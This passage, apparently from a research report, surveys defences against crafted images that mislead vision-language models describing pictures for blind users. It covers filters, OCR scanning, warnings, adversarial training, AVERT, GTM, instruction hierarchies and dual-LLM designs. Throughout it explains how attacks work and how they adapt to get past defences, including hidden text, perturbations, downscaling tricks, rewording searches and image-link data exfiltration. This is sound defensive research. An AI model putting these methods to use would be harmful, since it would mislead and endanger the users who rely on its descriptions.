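Smoothing filters replace each pixel with a value calculated from that pixel and its neighbours. An averaging filter uses the mean, and a median filter uses the middle value. Both suppress isolated changes, and both reduced VISTA's success more than compression did.

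Purification uses a second AI model to rebuild the picture before the main model receives it. In the diffusion version, the software first mixes the picture with random noise:

*y* = √*a* · (*x* + *δ*) + √(1 − *a*) · *n*

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the picture remains after noise is added. A diffusion model, trained to recover photographs from noise, then removes the noise in many small steps. The developer chooses *a* so that the noise hides the perturbation but leaves the main shapes, and the diffusion model fills in the rest with details typical of photographs. Large written instructions survive because they are among the main shapes, and a strong, coarse perturbation may survive for the same reason.

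The diffusion model may also fill in small print with plausible letters that were never there. This could be worse for a listener than blurring, because a model that receives a blurred dose may report that it can't read the number, but a sharp, wrong number gives it no sign of an error.

Jia and colleagues tested two purifiers that don't use diffusion. ComDefend compresses the picture with one neural network and reconstructs it with another, while DISCO recalculates each pixel from its surroundings. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded. Jia's team required a similarity score of at least 0.5, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy required at least 0.3.

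| Filter | Jia's attack, average of six models | VISTA, GPT-4o | VISTA, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 96% | 94% |
| JPEG, quality 75 (Jia) or 70 (VISTA) | 80.3% | 92% | 92% |
| Resizing to 512 pixels | not tested | 92% | 96% |
| 16 levels per colour | 77.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Total-variation minimisation, which reduces abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels | 73.7% | not tested | not tested |
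| Random noise | not tested | 68% | 68% |
| Median filter | 60.5% | 78% | 64% |
| Averaging filter | not tested | 62% | 56% |
| ComDefend | 61.8% | not tested | not tested |
| DISCO | 58.7% | not tested | not tested |

The median filter needs no training and takes very little computing time, yet it worked about as well as the two purifiers. Even with the best filter in place, Jia's attack was nearly as strong as M-Attack-v2, an attack from earlier in 2026, was with no filter (63.8 percent). Installing DISCO would have offset roughly a few months of improvement in attacks.

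The VISTA figures deserve less weight than Jia's. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used fewer pictures and a looser definition of success, yet they report only 9 percent success on Claude Sonnet 4.6 for an older attack, M-Attack, which succeeded in 43 percent of Jia's trials under the stricter definition. They also uploaded 100 VISTA pictures by hand to the ordinary websites for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and report that 92 percent worked. This suggests that any processing those sites apply does little to stop the attack. But the same attack averaged 79 percent on the three models in the main test, so the team may have chosen pictures that were likely to succeed.

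When an attack in this table fails, the model's description isn't necessarily correct. Both teams measured how closely the model's answer matched the attacker's target picture, not whether the model went back to describing the original. A filter might change the answer from the false bicycle to a vague "blurred object" and count as a successful defence, but the shopper would still not hear about the torn sofa.

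### How a filter can change a dose

Neither team reports what the filters do to small text, which a filter can damage without leaving any sign. Suppose a photographed label says "2.5 mg" in black digits with strokes two pixels wide, and the decimal point is two pixels square. The median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine-pixel square centred on it. For a pixel inside a straight stroke, six of the nine are black, so the stroke stays black. For a pixel in the decimal point, only four of the nine are black, so the point turns white. The digits are still legible, and the model may well read the dose as 25 mg.

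An attacker's instruction in large type would pass through a smoothing filter almost unchanged, so these filters suit photographs of scenes better than photographs of labels, menus and letters. Software could smooth only the pictures in which it finds no text, but an attacker could then avoid the filter by adding a few harmless words to a perturbed photograph.

### Searching for text

An OCR scanner looks for written instructions in the picture without changing it. It can't detect a perturbation, which contains no text. It also has to distinguish suspicious text from harmless text, which is difficult even when the letters are clear. *DIVA* (2026), a study of jailbreak images, used pictures with a single harmful keyword written on them, and OCR found the keyword in every picture tested. But the keywords included "beat", "steal" and "gun", which also appear in many harmless pictures. A filter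 that blocked them would block a recipe that says to beat two eggs.

A scanner that removes anything phrased as a command, instead of searching for keywords, would also remove the directions on a medicine packet, such as "Take one tablet with food" and "Do not drive". A blind person may have photographed the packet to find out those directions.

The scanner must also be able to read everything the main model can read. Older OCR software often starts by turning every pixel above some brightness white and the rest black. If a wall has a brightness of 200 and the letters on it have a brightness of 208, both turn white and the letters vanish. The vision encoder has no such step, so it still receives the difference of 8. In Zhu's experiment, that difference was enough to change many of a large LLaVA model's answers. OCR software can adjust the threshold for each part of the picture, but then it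 is more likely to mistake the wall's texture for writing.

Some models obey fainter text than others. When Chen and colleagues partly reduced the contrast of their instructions, the attack success rate fell from 47 to 13 percent on GPT-5.5 and to zero on Claude Opus 4.7, but only from 85 to 82 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A scanner that catches all the text Claude would obey may therefore miss text that Gemini would obey.

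Tilted text can also defeat OCR software that finds lines of text by looking for the blank rows between them, a step that a vision encoder doesn't need. A line 600 pixels long, tilted by 10 degrees, rises about 104 pixels from one end to the other, so it crosses its neighbours' rows and the blank rows disappear.

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that tilting the text also made attacks less effective, and attributes this to the models' difficulty in reading it. It tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may read tilted text better, as DeepKeep claims without giving figures. A developer can help the scanner catch text it would otherwise miss by running it on several rotated and contrast-enhanced copies of each picture, though this takes longer.

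Another option is to use a vision-language model as the scanner, since it should be able to read roughly what the main model reads. It would still miss some text. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested vision-language models on extracting instructions written on pictures, and most detected them more than 80 percent of the time. The scanner would also be a language model, so the attacker's instruction might take control of it too.

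### Which copy of the picture to scan

Shrinking an image can reveal text that nobody can read at full size, as the Trail of Bits demonstrations showed. An app might scan a photograph 3,072 pixels wide, find no text, and pass it to a service that shrinks it to 768 pixels. If an attacker designed the photograph for that shrinking method, an instruction hidden in it would appear only after the scan.

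The app should therefore do any shrinking, compression or smoothing before it scans the picture, and then send the model exactly the file that it scanned. If the company that runs the model shrinks the picture again, the app's scan no longer covers what the model receives. The app can avoid this by sending pictures at a size that the model accepts unchanged, or the company can run the scan after its last resizing step. Some models receive a small overview of the whole picture together with enlarged sections, and the scanner has to inspect each of these images.

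### Warnings and the September 2026 tests

A warning tells the model that text inside a picture is information, not an instruction. It doesn't change the picture, so the small print stays readable, but the attack is still there and the model is only less likely to follow it. A warning can't help against a perturbation or a false "brand new" label, because neither is an instruction. A strict warning could also interfere with legitimate requests, such as help with a printed worksheet.

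Chen and colleagues tested two warnings, two kinds of image processing and three setups that used OCR. They reused the pictures they had prepared against the undefended models and counted how often each model still made the attacker's exact tool call.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning: treat all text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
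| Warning: use a tool only if the user's current message requires it | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Low-quality JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then restoring the size | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| OCR transcript with suspected instructions removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same transcript, plus a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full OCR transcript between two "untrusted data" notices | 21% | 6% | 5% |

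Placing the full transcript between two notices gave the best results overall, though GPT-5.5 did better with halved resolution and Claude Opus 4.7 with the cleaned transcript and a warning. Each figure comes from 100 cases, so differences of a few points mean little. The tests didn't include combinations, such as halving the resolution and adding the notices.

In all three OCR arrangements, the model received the original picture as well as the transcript, so removing the instruction from the transcript still left it in the picture. This helps to explain why the cleaned transcript did so little on its own. Withholding the picture would solve that problem for a question about a printed form, but an image-description feature needs the picture.

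Much of the protection seems to come from the notices. The plain warning about text in images cut the rates to 36, 11 and 14 percent without any OCR. Adding the transcript, with notices around it, cut them further to 21, 6 and 5 percent. The further improvement on Claude is small enough to be chance, but the improvements on the other two models probably aren't. The full transcript may help because it shows the model the attacker's sentence already labelled as untrusted, while the cleaned one leaves the model to find that sentence in the picture itself.

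The second warning shows that the effect of a warning's wording can be unpredictable. It gave the opening words of the basic attack as an example of what to ignore, an advantage a real defender might not have. GPT-5.5 still made the attacker's tool call in 46 percent of cases.

Halving the resolution affected the three models very differently, perhaps partly because they differ in how readily they follow small text. In the team's separate tests with tiny letters, Gemini 3.1 Pro still obeyed most of the time and GPT-5.5 rarely did. Claude fits this explanation less well, because it also rarely obeyed tiny letters but still made the tool call in a quarter of cases at half resolution.

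These rates probably overstate how much blurring would protect an image-description feature. A little blur can stop a tool call, which has to be exact, but a false description still misleads the user when the model gets a few letters wrong. The tests measured only the attack's success, so they don't show how often the defended models could still answer users' questions about the documents. Halving the resolution of a scanned page would probably lead to fewer correct answers.

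### Attackers who expect the filter

Chen and colleagues didn't tune their pictures to any of these defences, and Jia's team doesn't report tuning its perturbations to the filters. But an attacker who knows that a filter *T* is in use can minimise *L*(*T*(*x* + *δ*)) instead of *L*(*x* + *δ*), so that the perturbation still works after filtering. Jia's team already does something similar when it optimises each perturbation on brighter, darker and tinted copies of the picture. An attacker could add compressed and smoothed copies.

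To adapt to the defence, an attacker who uses written instructions only has to keep rewording them while it is switched on. On the undefended Claude Opus 4.7, persistent rewording raised the success rate more than tenfold. The 6 percent success rate that remained on Claude with the transcript and notices might therefore rise under a new search. The team notes that in an earlier evaluation of typed injections, adaptive attacks beat every combination of model and defence tested. Measuring how much the notices help would require repeating the 1,600-attempt search against a model that uses them.

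## Can the model be made harder to fool?

Filters and warnings leave the model unchanged, but anyone who has the model's parameters can also retrain the parts that misread crafted images or check its internal calculations for signs of an attack. An app developer who rents access to a closed model can do neither, so these defences are available mainly to companies that make models and developers who build on open ones.

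### Training the vision encoder on attacks

A perturbation works when a tiny change in the pixels causes a large change in the encoder's vectors. In adversarial training, the training software attacks the encoder while it is still learning. For each picture, it computes the perturbation that does the most damage, then adjusts the encoder's parameters *θ* to reduce that damage:

minimise over *θ* the average of max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*), subject to |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every *i*

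Here the loss *L* measures how wrong the encoder is. The attacker's half of the calculation raises *L*, and the training lowers it. If the software takes three attack steps per picture, and each requires about as much computation as an ordinary training step, training requires roughly four times as much computation as it would without the attack steps.

FARE, a robust version of CLIP from 2024, came from a team that included Schlarmann and Hein. Its loss is the distance between the new encoder's vectors for the altered picture and the original CLIP's vectors for the unaltered one:

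*L* = ‖*f*(*x* + *δ*) − *f*₀(*x*)‖²

Since FARE's vectors stay close to CLIP's, a developer can put FARE into an existing model without retraining the language part. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that staying this close to CLIP limits how robust the encoder can become. They tried AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder the same size as CLIP's that another team had trained under attack from the start, on a web-scale collection of pictures and text. Its vectors don't match CLIP's, so Malik's team trained LLaVA's projection and language model to work with it.

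The table shows how LLaVA performed with each encoder. The caption columns give CIDEr scores. In the attack columns, the attacker had the model's parameters and a budget of 8/255, and aimed only to make the output wrong.

| Vision encoder | Clean captions, COCO photographs | Clean captions, Flickr30k photographs | Captions under attack, average | Questions about text in photographs, clean | The same questions under attack |
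|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.3 | 79.4 | 1.1 | 42.9% | 0% |
| FARE | 108.7 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 71.9 | 41.6 | 39.0% | 16.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with attacks during LLaVA's training too | 112.8 | 64.8 | 43.5 | 36.3% | 18.4% |

AdvXLCLIP-L captioned clean pictures almost as well as CLIP, and a larger version scored slightly higher than CLIP on COCO. FARE's scores fell further below CLIP's, especially on questions about text. For the version in the last row, the paper's main text gives an average clean score of 92.1, but the two scores in its table average 88.8.

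The difference is clearest when the attacker wants a particular false caption. Malik and colleagues tried to force three captions on each of 25 photographs, with 10,000 steps per attempt. The attacks almost always succeeded against CLIP. FARE gave partial protection at 4/255, but most attacks succeeded at 8/255. Both AdvXLCLIP-L versions suppressed the attacks and still captioned the photographs well. Seventy-five attempts are enough to show a difference this large, but too few to measure the failure rate precisely.

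The robust models are still easy to degrade. AdvXLCLIP-L's average caption score falls from 96.1 to 41.6 under attack, so a listener would often get a poor description even when the attacker couldn't choose what it said. On VizWiz, a set of blind people's photographs and questions, AdvXLCLIP-L got 23.0 percent correct under attack, no better than FARE's 23.9 percent. The main captioning tests also stop at pixel changes of 8/255, half the limit that transfer attacks on closed models now use.

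Adding attacks late in an ordinary model's training doesn't produce these gains. When Malik's team tried this with LLaVA and the standard CLIP encoder, the average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the model still failed completely under the stronger attack. The team concludes that the encoder has to be robust first. Continuing to adjust the robust encoder during LLaVA's training also weakened the encoder.

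None of this training teaches the encoder to ignore words. A robust encoder should still read a "brand new" label on the sofa correctly, because it processes the label as part of the scene.

### AVERT: repairing only suspect answers

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *AVERT*, leave the model's parameters alone and intervene while it answers. Their defence relies on how the language model reads a picture. At each layer, components called attention heads gather information for the word the model is processing. A head takes a weighted sum of vectors **v**ₘ, called values, one for each square of the picture and each piece of text. The picture's share of the sum is

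Σ *a*ₘ**v**ₘ

where the weight *a*ₘ says how much attention the head pays to square *m*. Suppose a perturbation adds the same vector **c** to the value of every square. The sum becomes

Σ *a*ₘ(**v**ₘ + **c**) = Σ *a*ₘ**v**ₘ + **c** Σ *a*ₘ

The extra term reaches the text no matter which squares the head attends to. In the team's tests, removing this shared shift stopped 90 percent of one family of attacks and 54 percent of another, while removing a random direction stopped 8 percent.

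To calculate the shift exactly, the defender would need the original picture, which only the attacker has. Nguyen and colleagues estimate it by comparing each head's output with averages from 273 clean pictures. They then look for further directions **u** in which the picture is unusually active:

*λ*(**u**) = (activity along **u** for this picture) / (typical activity along **u** for clean pictures)

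The shift and the directions with the highest ratios form what the team calls the anomalous value subspace. AVERT finds 16 to 64 such directions out of 128 in each head, depending on the model.

Removing these directions from every picture would also remove some genuine detail, since clean pictures use them too. So AVERT lets the model write its answer as usual and then runs two tests on it.

One test measures how much the answer depends on the unusual directions. AVERT removes them, recalculates the probability of each token already written, and averages the fall in log probability over the three tokens that lose most. In one example, an attack made the model caption a street scene as if it showed zebras. The average fall was 5.91, making those tokens about 370 times less likely, compared with that model's threshold of 3.59, or about 36 times.

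The other test checks whether the answer depends on the question. AVERT keeps the picture and the answer but replaces the user's request with unrelated questions, such as "What is 17 plus 25?" An accurate description of a sofa then becomes a very unlikely answer. Many perturbations force the same answer whatever the user asks, so a forced answer stays about as likely as before.

If either test exceeds its threshold, AVERT has the model answer again with the unusual directions removed from every square's values:

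**v**′ = **v** − *WW*ᵀ**v**

The columns of *W* are the directions. Otherwise, the user gets the first answer unchanged. On development data, the tests flagged 99.5 percent of successful attacks and 5.2 percent of clean answers.

The team tested the AVERT defence on four open models (Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA and InternVL2.5) against attackers who knew each model's parameters but not the defence. The attacks forced false captions, advertisements, malicious links and tool calls. AVERT cut their average success rate from 86–90 percent to at most 0.6 percent. Across 13 tests on clean images, the models kept 96 to 98.5 percent of their usual scores. The team developed AVERT without using two of the four attack types, and these succeeded no more often than the other two, which suggests that the defence isn't tuned only to familiar attacks.

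Blocking the attacker's sentence doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Among attacks that would have succeeded, the defended models answered the user's question in only 60 to 70 percent of cases. Many failures involved objects that weren't in the picture. In one case, the user asked about the breed of a dog in a photograph of a baseball player. The undefended model, given the clean picture, said there was no dog, but the defended model, given the attacked picture, said it was a dachshund. A blind user listening to the answer wouldn't hear the malicious message, but would hear an invented detail that sounds just as certain.

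AVERT also suits image description less well than short questions. It flags long answers more often, roughly doubles the average computing time, and has to examine the whole answer before a screen reader can start speaking it. It addresses only perturbations, not written instructions.

### Masking the squares that matter most

AVERT is partly a response to a defence from earlier in 2026 that needs less computation. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) blanked out short runs of the image vectors in an attacked picture and checked whether the attack still worked. Blanking most runs made no difference, but the attack depended on a few narrow ones. Even when a perturbation covers the whole picture, its effect can depend on a small number of squares.

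Their method, gradient token masking (GTM), looks for those squares before the model writes anything. Let **e**ⱼ be the vector for square *j*, and **h** the vector in the model's last layer from which it chooses its first word. The score for each square is

*s*ⱼ = ‖∇ⱼ ‖**h**‖ ‖

which measures how quickly the length of **h** changes when **e**ⱼ changes. GTM sets the highest-scoring 5 percent of the vectors to zero, about 13 of the 256 in the first version of LLaVA, and the model answers from the rest.

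A simpler score would use the probability of the first word instead of **h**. This works less well when the attacker's sentence begins with the same word as an honest answer, such as "The", because the first word then reveals little about the attack. In such cases, 31 percent of attacks got through with the simpler score and 25 percent with GTM's, a modest improvement. Zhang and colleagues also prove that GTM ranks the squares in nearly the same order as the attacker's full loss would. However, the proof assumes that the direction driving the rest of the false sentence roughly matches **h**, which is much of what needs to be proved.

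GTM cut the success rate of one attack family from over 90 percent to less than 2 percent on three open models when the attackers didn't know about the defence. Each answer took 3.50 seconds with GTM and 3.28 seconds without it. Nguyen's team ran GTM alongside AVERT and DiffPure, a diffusion purifier that rebuilds each picture before the model processes it. These are the results for Qwen2-VL.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Clean performance kept | Score on clean documents | Score on clean web pages | User's question answered under attack | Running time |
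|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 100% | 93.3 | 60.7 | 0.2% | 1.00× |
| DiffPure | 0.0% | 68.5% | 14.0 | 17.8 | 73.9% | 6.84× |
| GTM | 1.8% | 90.4% | 85.0 | 36.8 | 58.5% | 1.19× |
| AVERT | 0.6% | 98.0% | 92.6 | 59.7 | 59.5% | 2.13× |

GTM handles fine detail poorly. In this comparison, it lowered the model's score on web pages, which screen-reader users need described, by almost 40 percent. Zhang's team describes the loss on ordinary tasks as almost nil, but scores in its appendix fall from 62.3 to 56.8 on a general test and from 67.6 to 61.8 percent on a test of tiny objects in large photographs. DiffPure blocked every attack and recovered the most answers, but left the model almost unable to read documents.

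### Teaching a model whose instructions count

Training against instructions written in an image aims to teach the model to read the words without letting them overrule a more trusted source. An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources, usually with the developer's system message first, the user's request next, and material from tools or web pages last.

Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on such conflicts. In a typical example, the system message requires exactly three paragraphs, and the user's request either fits that rule or breaks it. The model reasons and answers, and a short program checks whether the answer follows the higher-ranking instruction, so the team didn't need people or another AI model to grade answers during training. The text set contained 7,192 examples, half with a conflict and half without. A second set showed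 the same user requests as pictures of text, and a third mixed the two.

The team then tested the models on jailbreak images. None of the training examples involved harmful requests, so any improvement had to come from learning the ranking. The table shows success rates for FigStep, which puts the whole request in the picture, and for a harder attack that splits the request between picture and text.

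| Version | FigStep, 4 billion parameters | Split request, 4 billion | FigStep, 8 billion | Split request, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.0% | 29.0% | 4.2% | 13.2% |
| Safety instructions only | 13.8% | 27.0% | 0% | 11.4% |
| Plus training on text | 9.8% | 11.2% | 0% | 5.4% |
| Plus training on pictures of text | 8.5% | 7.4% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Plus training on both | 0% | 5.4% | 0% | 4.4% |

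Training on typed conflicts only partly carried over to pictures. Adding pictures to the training helped, mostly in the smaller model. This pattern did not hold when the attack also mirrored the text. On the larger model, safety instructions alone cut that attack's success rate from 24.3 to 10.6 percent, while the rate for every trained version was at least 15.3 percent. The comparison is uneven because the rates exclude requests a model couldn't decode, and the trained models decoded the mirrored text more often, so they had more harmful requests to refuse.

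These results concern users who attack the provider. The training treats text in a picture as part of the user's request, which is reasonable when the user made the picture. But when a blind shopper opens a seller's photograph, the model would treat the seller's text as part of the shopper's request. Half of the training examples contain no conflict, and in those Sansoterra and colleagues also reward the model for carrying out requests shown as pictures. This could make the model more willing to follow a seller's hidden instruction when no system rule forbids it, although the main tests don't cover this case.

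Protecting the shopper requires ranking her request above the picture. *ARGUS* (2025) describes a way to train for this using direct preference optimisation. Each training example pairs a good answer *y*⁺, which follows the user, with a bad answer *y*⁻, which follows the instruction in the picture. The standard loss is

*L* = −log *σ*(*β*[log(*p*(*y*⁺)/*p*₀(*y*⁺)) − log(*p*(*y*⁻)/*p*₀(*y*⁻))])

where *p* is the probability under the model in training, *p*₀ the probability before training began, *σ* a function that squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and *β* a constant that sets how sharply the model should separate the two. The loss falls as the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one. The same training could teach a description feature to report a notice in a picture instead of passing on its contents as advice. It wouldn't help with a false "brand new" label.

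*Render Before Reading* (2026) uses images to defend against untrusted text. Its method, Pictionary, turns the text into a picture before the model reads it. The paper argues that models learn to follow instructions almost entirely from typed examples, so they should be less likely to follow instructions shown as images. If the argument is right, it helps explain why plain written instructions in Chen and colleagues' scanned documents rarely produced a tool call. It also implies that this resistance is a side effect of how developers have trained models so far, and that more training on requests in pictures could erode it.

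### What an injection rate measures

Outsiders can't inspect how companies train their closed models, so they have to judge the models by how often attacks succeed in tests. The general benchmark that Schneier reported covers instructions hidden in outside content but doesn't give a rate for images. Resistance to text attacks isn't a reliable guide to resistance to image attacks, since OpenAI's models got better at resisting the former and worse at resisting the latter in Ford and colleagues' jailbreak tests.

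Resisting injected instructions does not protect a model from misperceiving an image. Jia and colleagues' perturbations usually misled Claude Opus 5, and they contained no instruction for the model to refuse. A company could therefore truthfully report a very low rate of successful injections for a model that often describes altered photographs wrongly.

The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

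1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The split-request attack succeeded against the larger Qwen3-VL in 13.2 percent of single attempts. The formula predicts a success rate of 35 percent for three attempts, and Sansoterra's team measured 38.6 percent. With the mixed training, the rate rose only from 4.4 percent for one attempt to 7.0 percent for three, so the remaining successes were probably concentrated in a few requests.

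### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers often test a new defence using attacks that worked on undefended models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests reveal little about security, because a real attacker can change the attack once the defence is in place. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences for language models. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

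Their automated attacks all use an adaptive search, in which software proposes candidate attacks, scores the defended model's responses, and uses the most promising candidates to propose better ones. The team also ran a contest in which over 500 people tried to beat the defences by hand. One defence marks trusted text, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Both resemble the warnings in Chen and colleagues' tests. Existing attacks beat them as little as 1 percent of the time, but the adaptive search beat both more than 95 percent of the time. The 12 defences also included three that train a model on examples of attacks, and none of the 12 proved robust.

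All these attacks used typed text, so the percentages don't transfer directly to images, but the argument does, and it originated in research on images. Nasr and colleagues note that researchers spent a decade publishing defences against image perturbations, which simple variants of known attacks then broke. Images are in one respect easier to attack than text, because software can calculate which way to change each pixel value. The team found such calculations unreliable for text, and people often did better than automated methods.

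A stranger who posts a photograph won't know which defence an app uses or have unlimited computing time, which limits the risk today. But a defence that works only while it stays secret can fail for every user at once when somebody works it out, and anyone can read the code of an open-source defence. Nasr's team accepts that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes an impossible amount of computation, but a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics cards doesn't meet that standard.

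GTM and AVERT were both tested against attackers who knew the defence. In the GTM test, the attacker optimised a jailbreak image with the masking switched on, so the perturbation had to work through the unmasked squares. In the AVERT test, the attacker's image had to produce the false answer even after the defence removed the unusual directions.

| Defence and test | No defence | Defence, attacker unaware | Defence, attacker aware |
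|---|---|---|---|
| GTM, changes of up to 32 brightness steps | 82.7% | 0.9% | 19.1% |
| GTM, up to 64 steps | 68.2% | 0.0% | 31.8% |
| AVERT, one picture for many questions | 84.4% | 0.6%, from the main test | 25.8% |
| AVERT, one picture for one known question | 75.0% | 0.6%, from the main test | 22.9% |

All four rows are for Qwen2-VL. Both defences still stop most attacks and work much better than the text defences, but aware attackers succeed at least 20 times as often as unaware ones. The last row is the most relevant to image description, because the attacker can learn the prompt in advance.

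Nguyen's team also tested an attack designed to pass AVERT's two tests and survive the removal. With many questions, this attack never worked, even on the undefended model. With one known question, it worked 16.7 percent of the time without AVERT and 14.6 percent with it. The team infers a trade-off in which an attack strong enough to succeed is also detectable. But AVERT stopped hardly any of the few attacks that worked, which suggests otherwise. The low success rates may also reflect a difficult optimisation problem that a better method could solve.

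The attackers in both tests had modest resources. The AVERT tests used 12 pictures for the many-question setting and 48 for the other, and the GTM attacks ran for 1,000 steps. Schlarmann and Hein's attack succeeded much more often with more steps, so the aware-attacker figures are better read as minimums.

Malik's team found a similar problem when it repeated an earlier experiment, which had reported that telling a model its picture might be altered made it more robust. Against a stronger attack, the same wording helped an ordinary model only marginally. Random noise looked more promising. It protected captions even from an attacker who optimised over many noisy copies of each picture, but the team says it doesn't protect against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence.

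## How can an application limit the harm of a successful attack?

None of the defences covered so far stops every crafted image, so a developer also has to plan for the ones that get through. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule that once a model has read untrusted input, the software around it must make it impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. A crafted image may still take control of the model, but the attacker gains less.

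Limits of this kind can work even when an attack goes undetected, but *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, points out that they need a clear specification of what the software should do. Such a specification is hard to write for a general assistant. It is very short for an image-description feature, which only has to take a picture and return text, so the developer can switch off nearly everything else.

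### Tools, private data and links

If the program gives the model no tools while it describes an image, any tool call the model writes will not run, and the screen reader will simply read it aloud as text. The program itself has to enforce this restriction, because crafted images in Chen and colleagues' tests triggered tool calls despite an instruction to use tools only when the user's request required them.

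In the same team's tests, telling the model to keep private details secret usually failed, but a model can't reveal details it never received. The app should therefore start a new session for each picture and send only the picture and a fixed prompt, leaving out the user's name, earlier conversations and the text of other tabs. A command that describes the whole screen weakens this protection, because it may send a message from the shopper's bank along with the seller's photograph. Follow-up questions need some memory, but the app can limit it to questions about the current picture and delete it when the user moves on.

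A model without tools can still leak data if the app displays its reply as formatted text, because the app may load a picture from an address that the model wrote, as Rehberger demonstrated. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn about links that a user might open. Displaying the reply as plain text sends nothing to the attacker, because the app loads no remote pictures and creates no active links. The user could still type in a web address from the reply. The app should also delete non-printing characters, which an attacker can use to hide data in text that the user later copies into an email.

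An app that reads image descriptions aloud also needs to separate them from its own messages. On a screen, it can put the description in a box, but a listener may hear both in the same voice. If the app announces "end of description", an attacker can make the model say the same words, followed by a fake request for a password. A tone or a second voice would mark the boundary more reliably, because plain text can't produce either.

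### Length, rate and requests

A cap of 100 words limits a description to 40 seconds at 150 words a minute, compared with almost three minutes for Qwen's average reply under Ni and colleagues' attack. The cap also limits the provider's bill. If processing a picture costs *c*₀, each token of output costs *c*₁, the cap is *N* tokens and a user may make *R* requests a day, then

daily cost per user ≤ *R*(*c*₀ + *c*₁*N*)

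As long as the app also fixes the size of the picture, nothing in the picture can raise this maximum. A long letter or menu won't fit within the maximum, but a "continue" command lets the listener decide whether to hear the rest.

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agents, includes rate limits on the requests a service receives and the calls it makes to other services. A limit on requests has to leave room for ordinary use. Google says the average TalkBack user encounters 90 unlabelled images a day, so a daily limit of 50 could cut many people off by the afternoon. A limit of 300 would rarely affect them, but an attacker who needed 1,600 attempts would have to spread them over six days or open more accounts. A rate limit wouldn't affect a transfer attack, which needs no trial queries.

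Describing pictures only on request reduces the number of crafted images that reach the model. Once a user has opted in, Chrome starts describing pictures when a page loads, so anyone who can place a picture on the page can get it to the model. If the shopper has to press a key for each description, a hostile advertisement beside the listing reaches the model only if she selects it. This does not protect her from a crafted photograph of the sofa, because she wants to know what that photograph shows.

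### Asking before acting

An application can ask the user to confirm before it sends a message or makes a payment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this for sensitive actions but expect it to work imperfectly. People who have to approve many requests get tired and may approve a dangerous one, and even an attentive user can miss a well-hidden change. The researchers judge that reviewing an email assistant's requests is fairly easy on a desktop screen but much harder through a voice or audio interface, which many blind people would use.

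When a program asks a user to approve a command, it should build the question from the command itself and read out the recipient, the full message and the names of any attachments. If the model words the question, an attacker can make it ask "Save this photograph?" when the command is to send the user's address to a seller.

This works for a command such as "send email", whose meaning is clear. But some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, and a click at position (512, 300) could close a window or confirm a purchase. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) identifies this ambiguity as the reason fixed security policies are hard to apply to such agents. The ambiguity also makes confirmation hard, especially for a user who can't see what is at that position.

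### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools. Ordinary software passes values between them.

Suppose the shopper tells an agent to contact the seller if the sofa is undamaged. The privileged model writes a short program before either model has seen the photograph:

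```
damaged = ask_picture(photo, "Is the sofa damaged?", allowed=["yes", "no"])
if damaged == "no":
    send_message(seller, "Is the sofa still available?")
```

The quarantined model then looks at the photograph and answers yes or no. If the photograph contains an instruction to send the seller her address, the instruction isn't carried out, because no line of the program sends the address. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal treatment of such designs, likewise argues that an injection can't add a tool call because the planner never receives the untrusted content.

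The photograph can still make the quarantined model answer "no" about a torn sofa. It could also influence any free text that the program copies from the model into a message. In CaMeL, a 2025 system built on this pattern, the surrounding software therefore tags each value with its origin and can refuse to send values from untrusted sources. A hijacked model can't change these tags because only the software sets them.

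The attacker's influence depends on how much information may pass from the quarantined model to the privileged one. A message of *n* characters, each from an alphabet of *A*, can take *A*ⁿ forms and so carries at most

*n* log₂ *A* bits

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, while 100 characters from the 95 that an English keyboard can type carry up to 657 bits, enough for a short instruction.

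*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise based on this idea. One agent reads the untrusted material, and a second agent can act. The first may send the second only short hints about what to do next, limited to 100 or 200 characters depending on the task, and a detector screens each hint. The design relies on the observation that attacks on the newest models tend to need long texts. In tests of different limits, longer hints helped the agent complete more tasks but also made attacks more likely to succeed.

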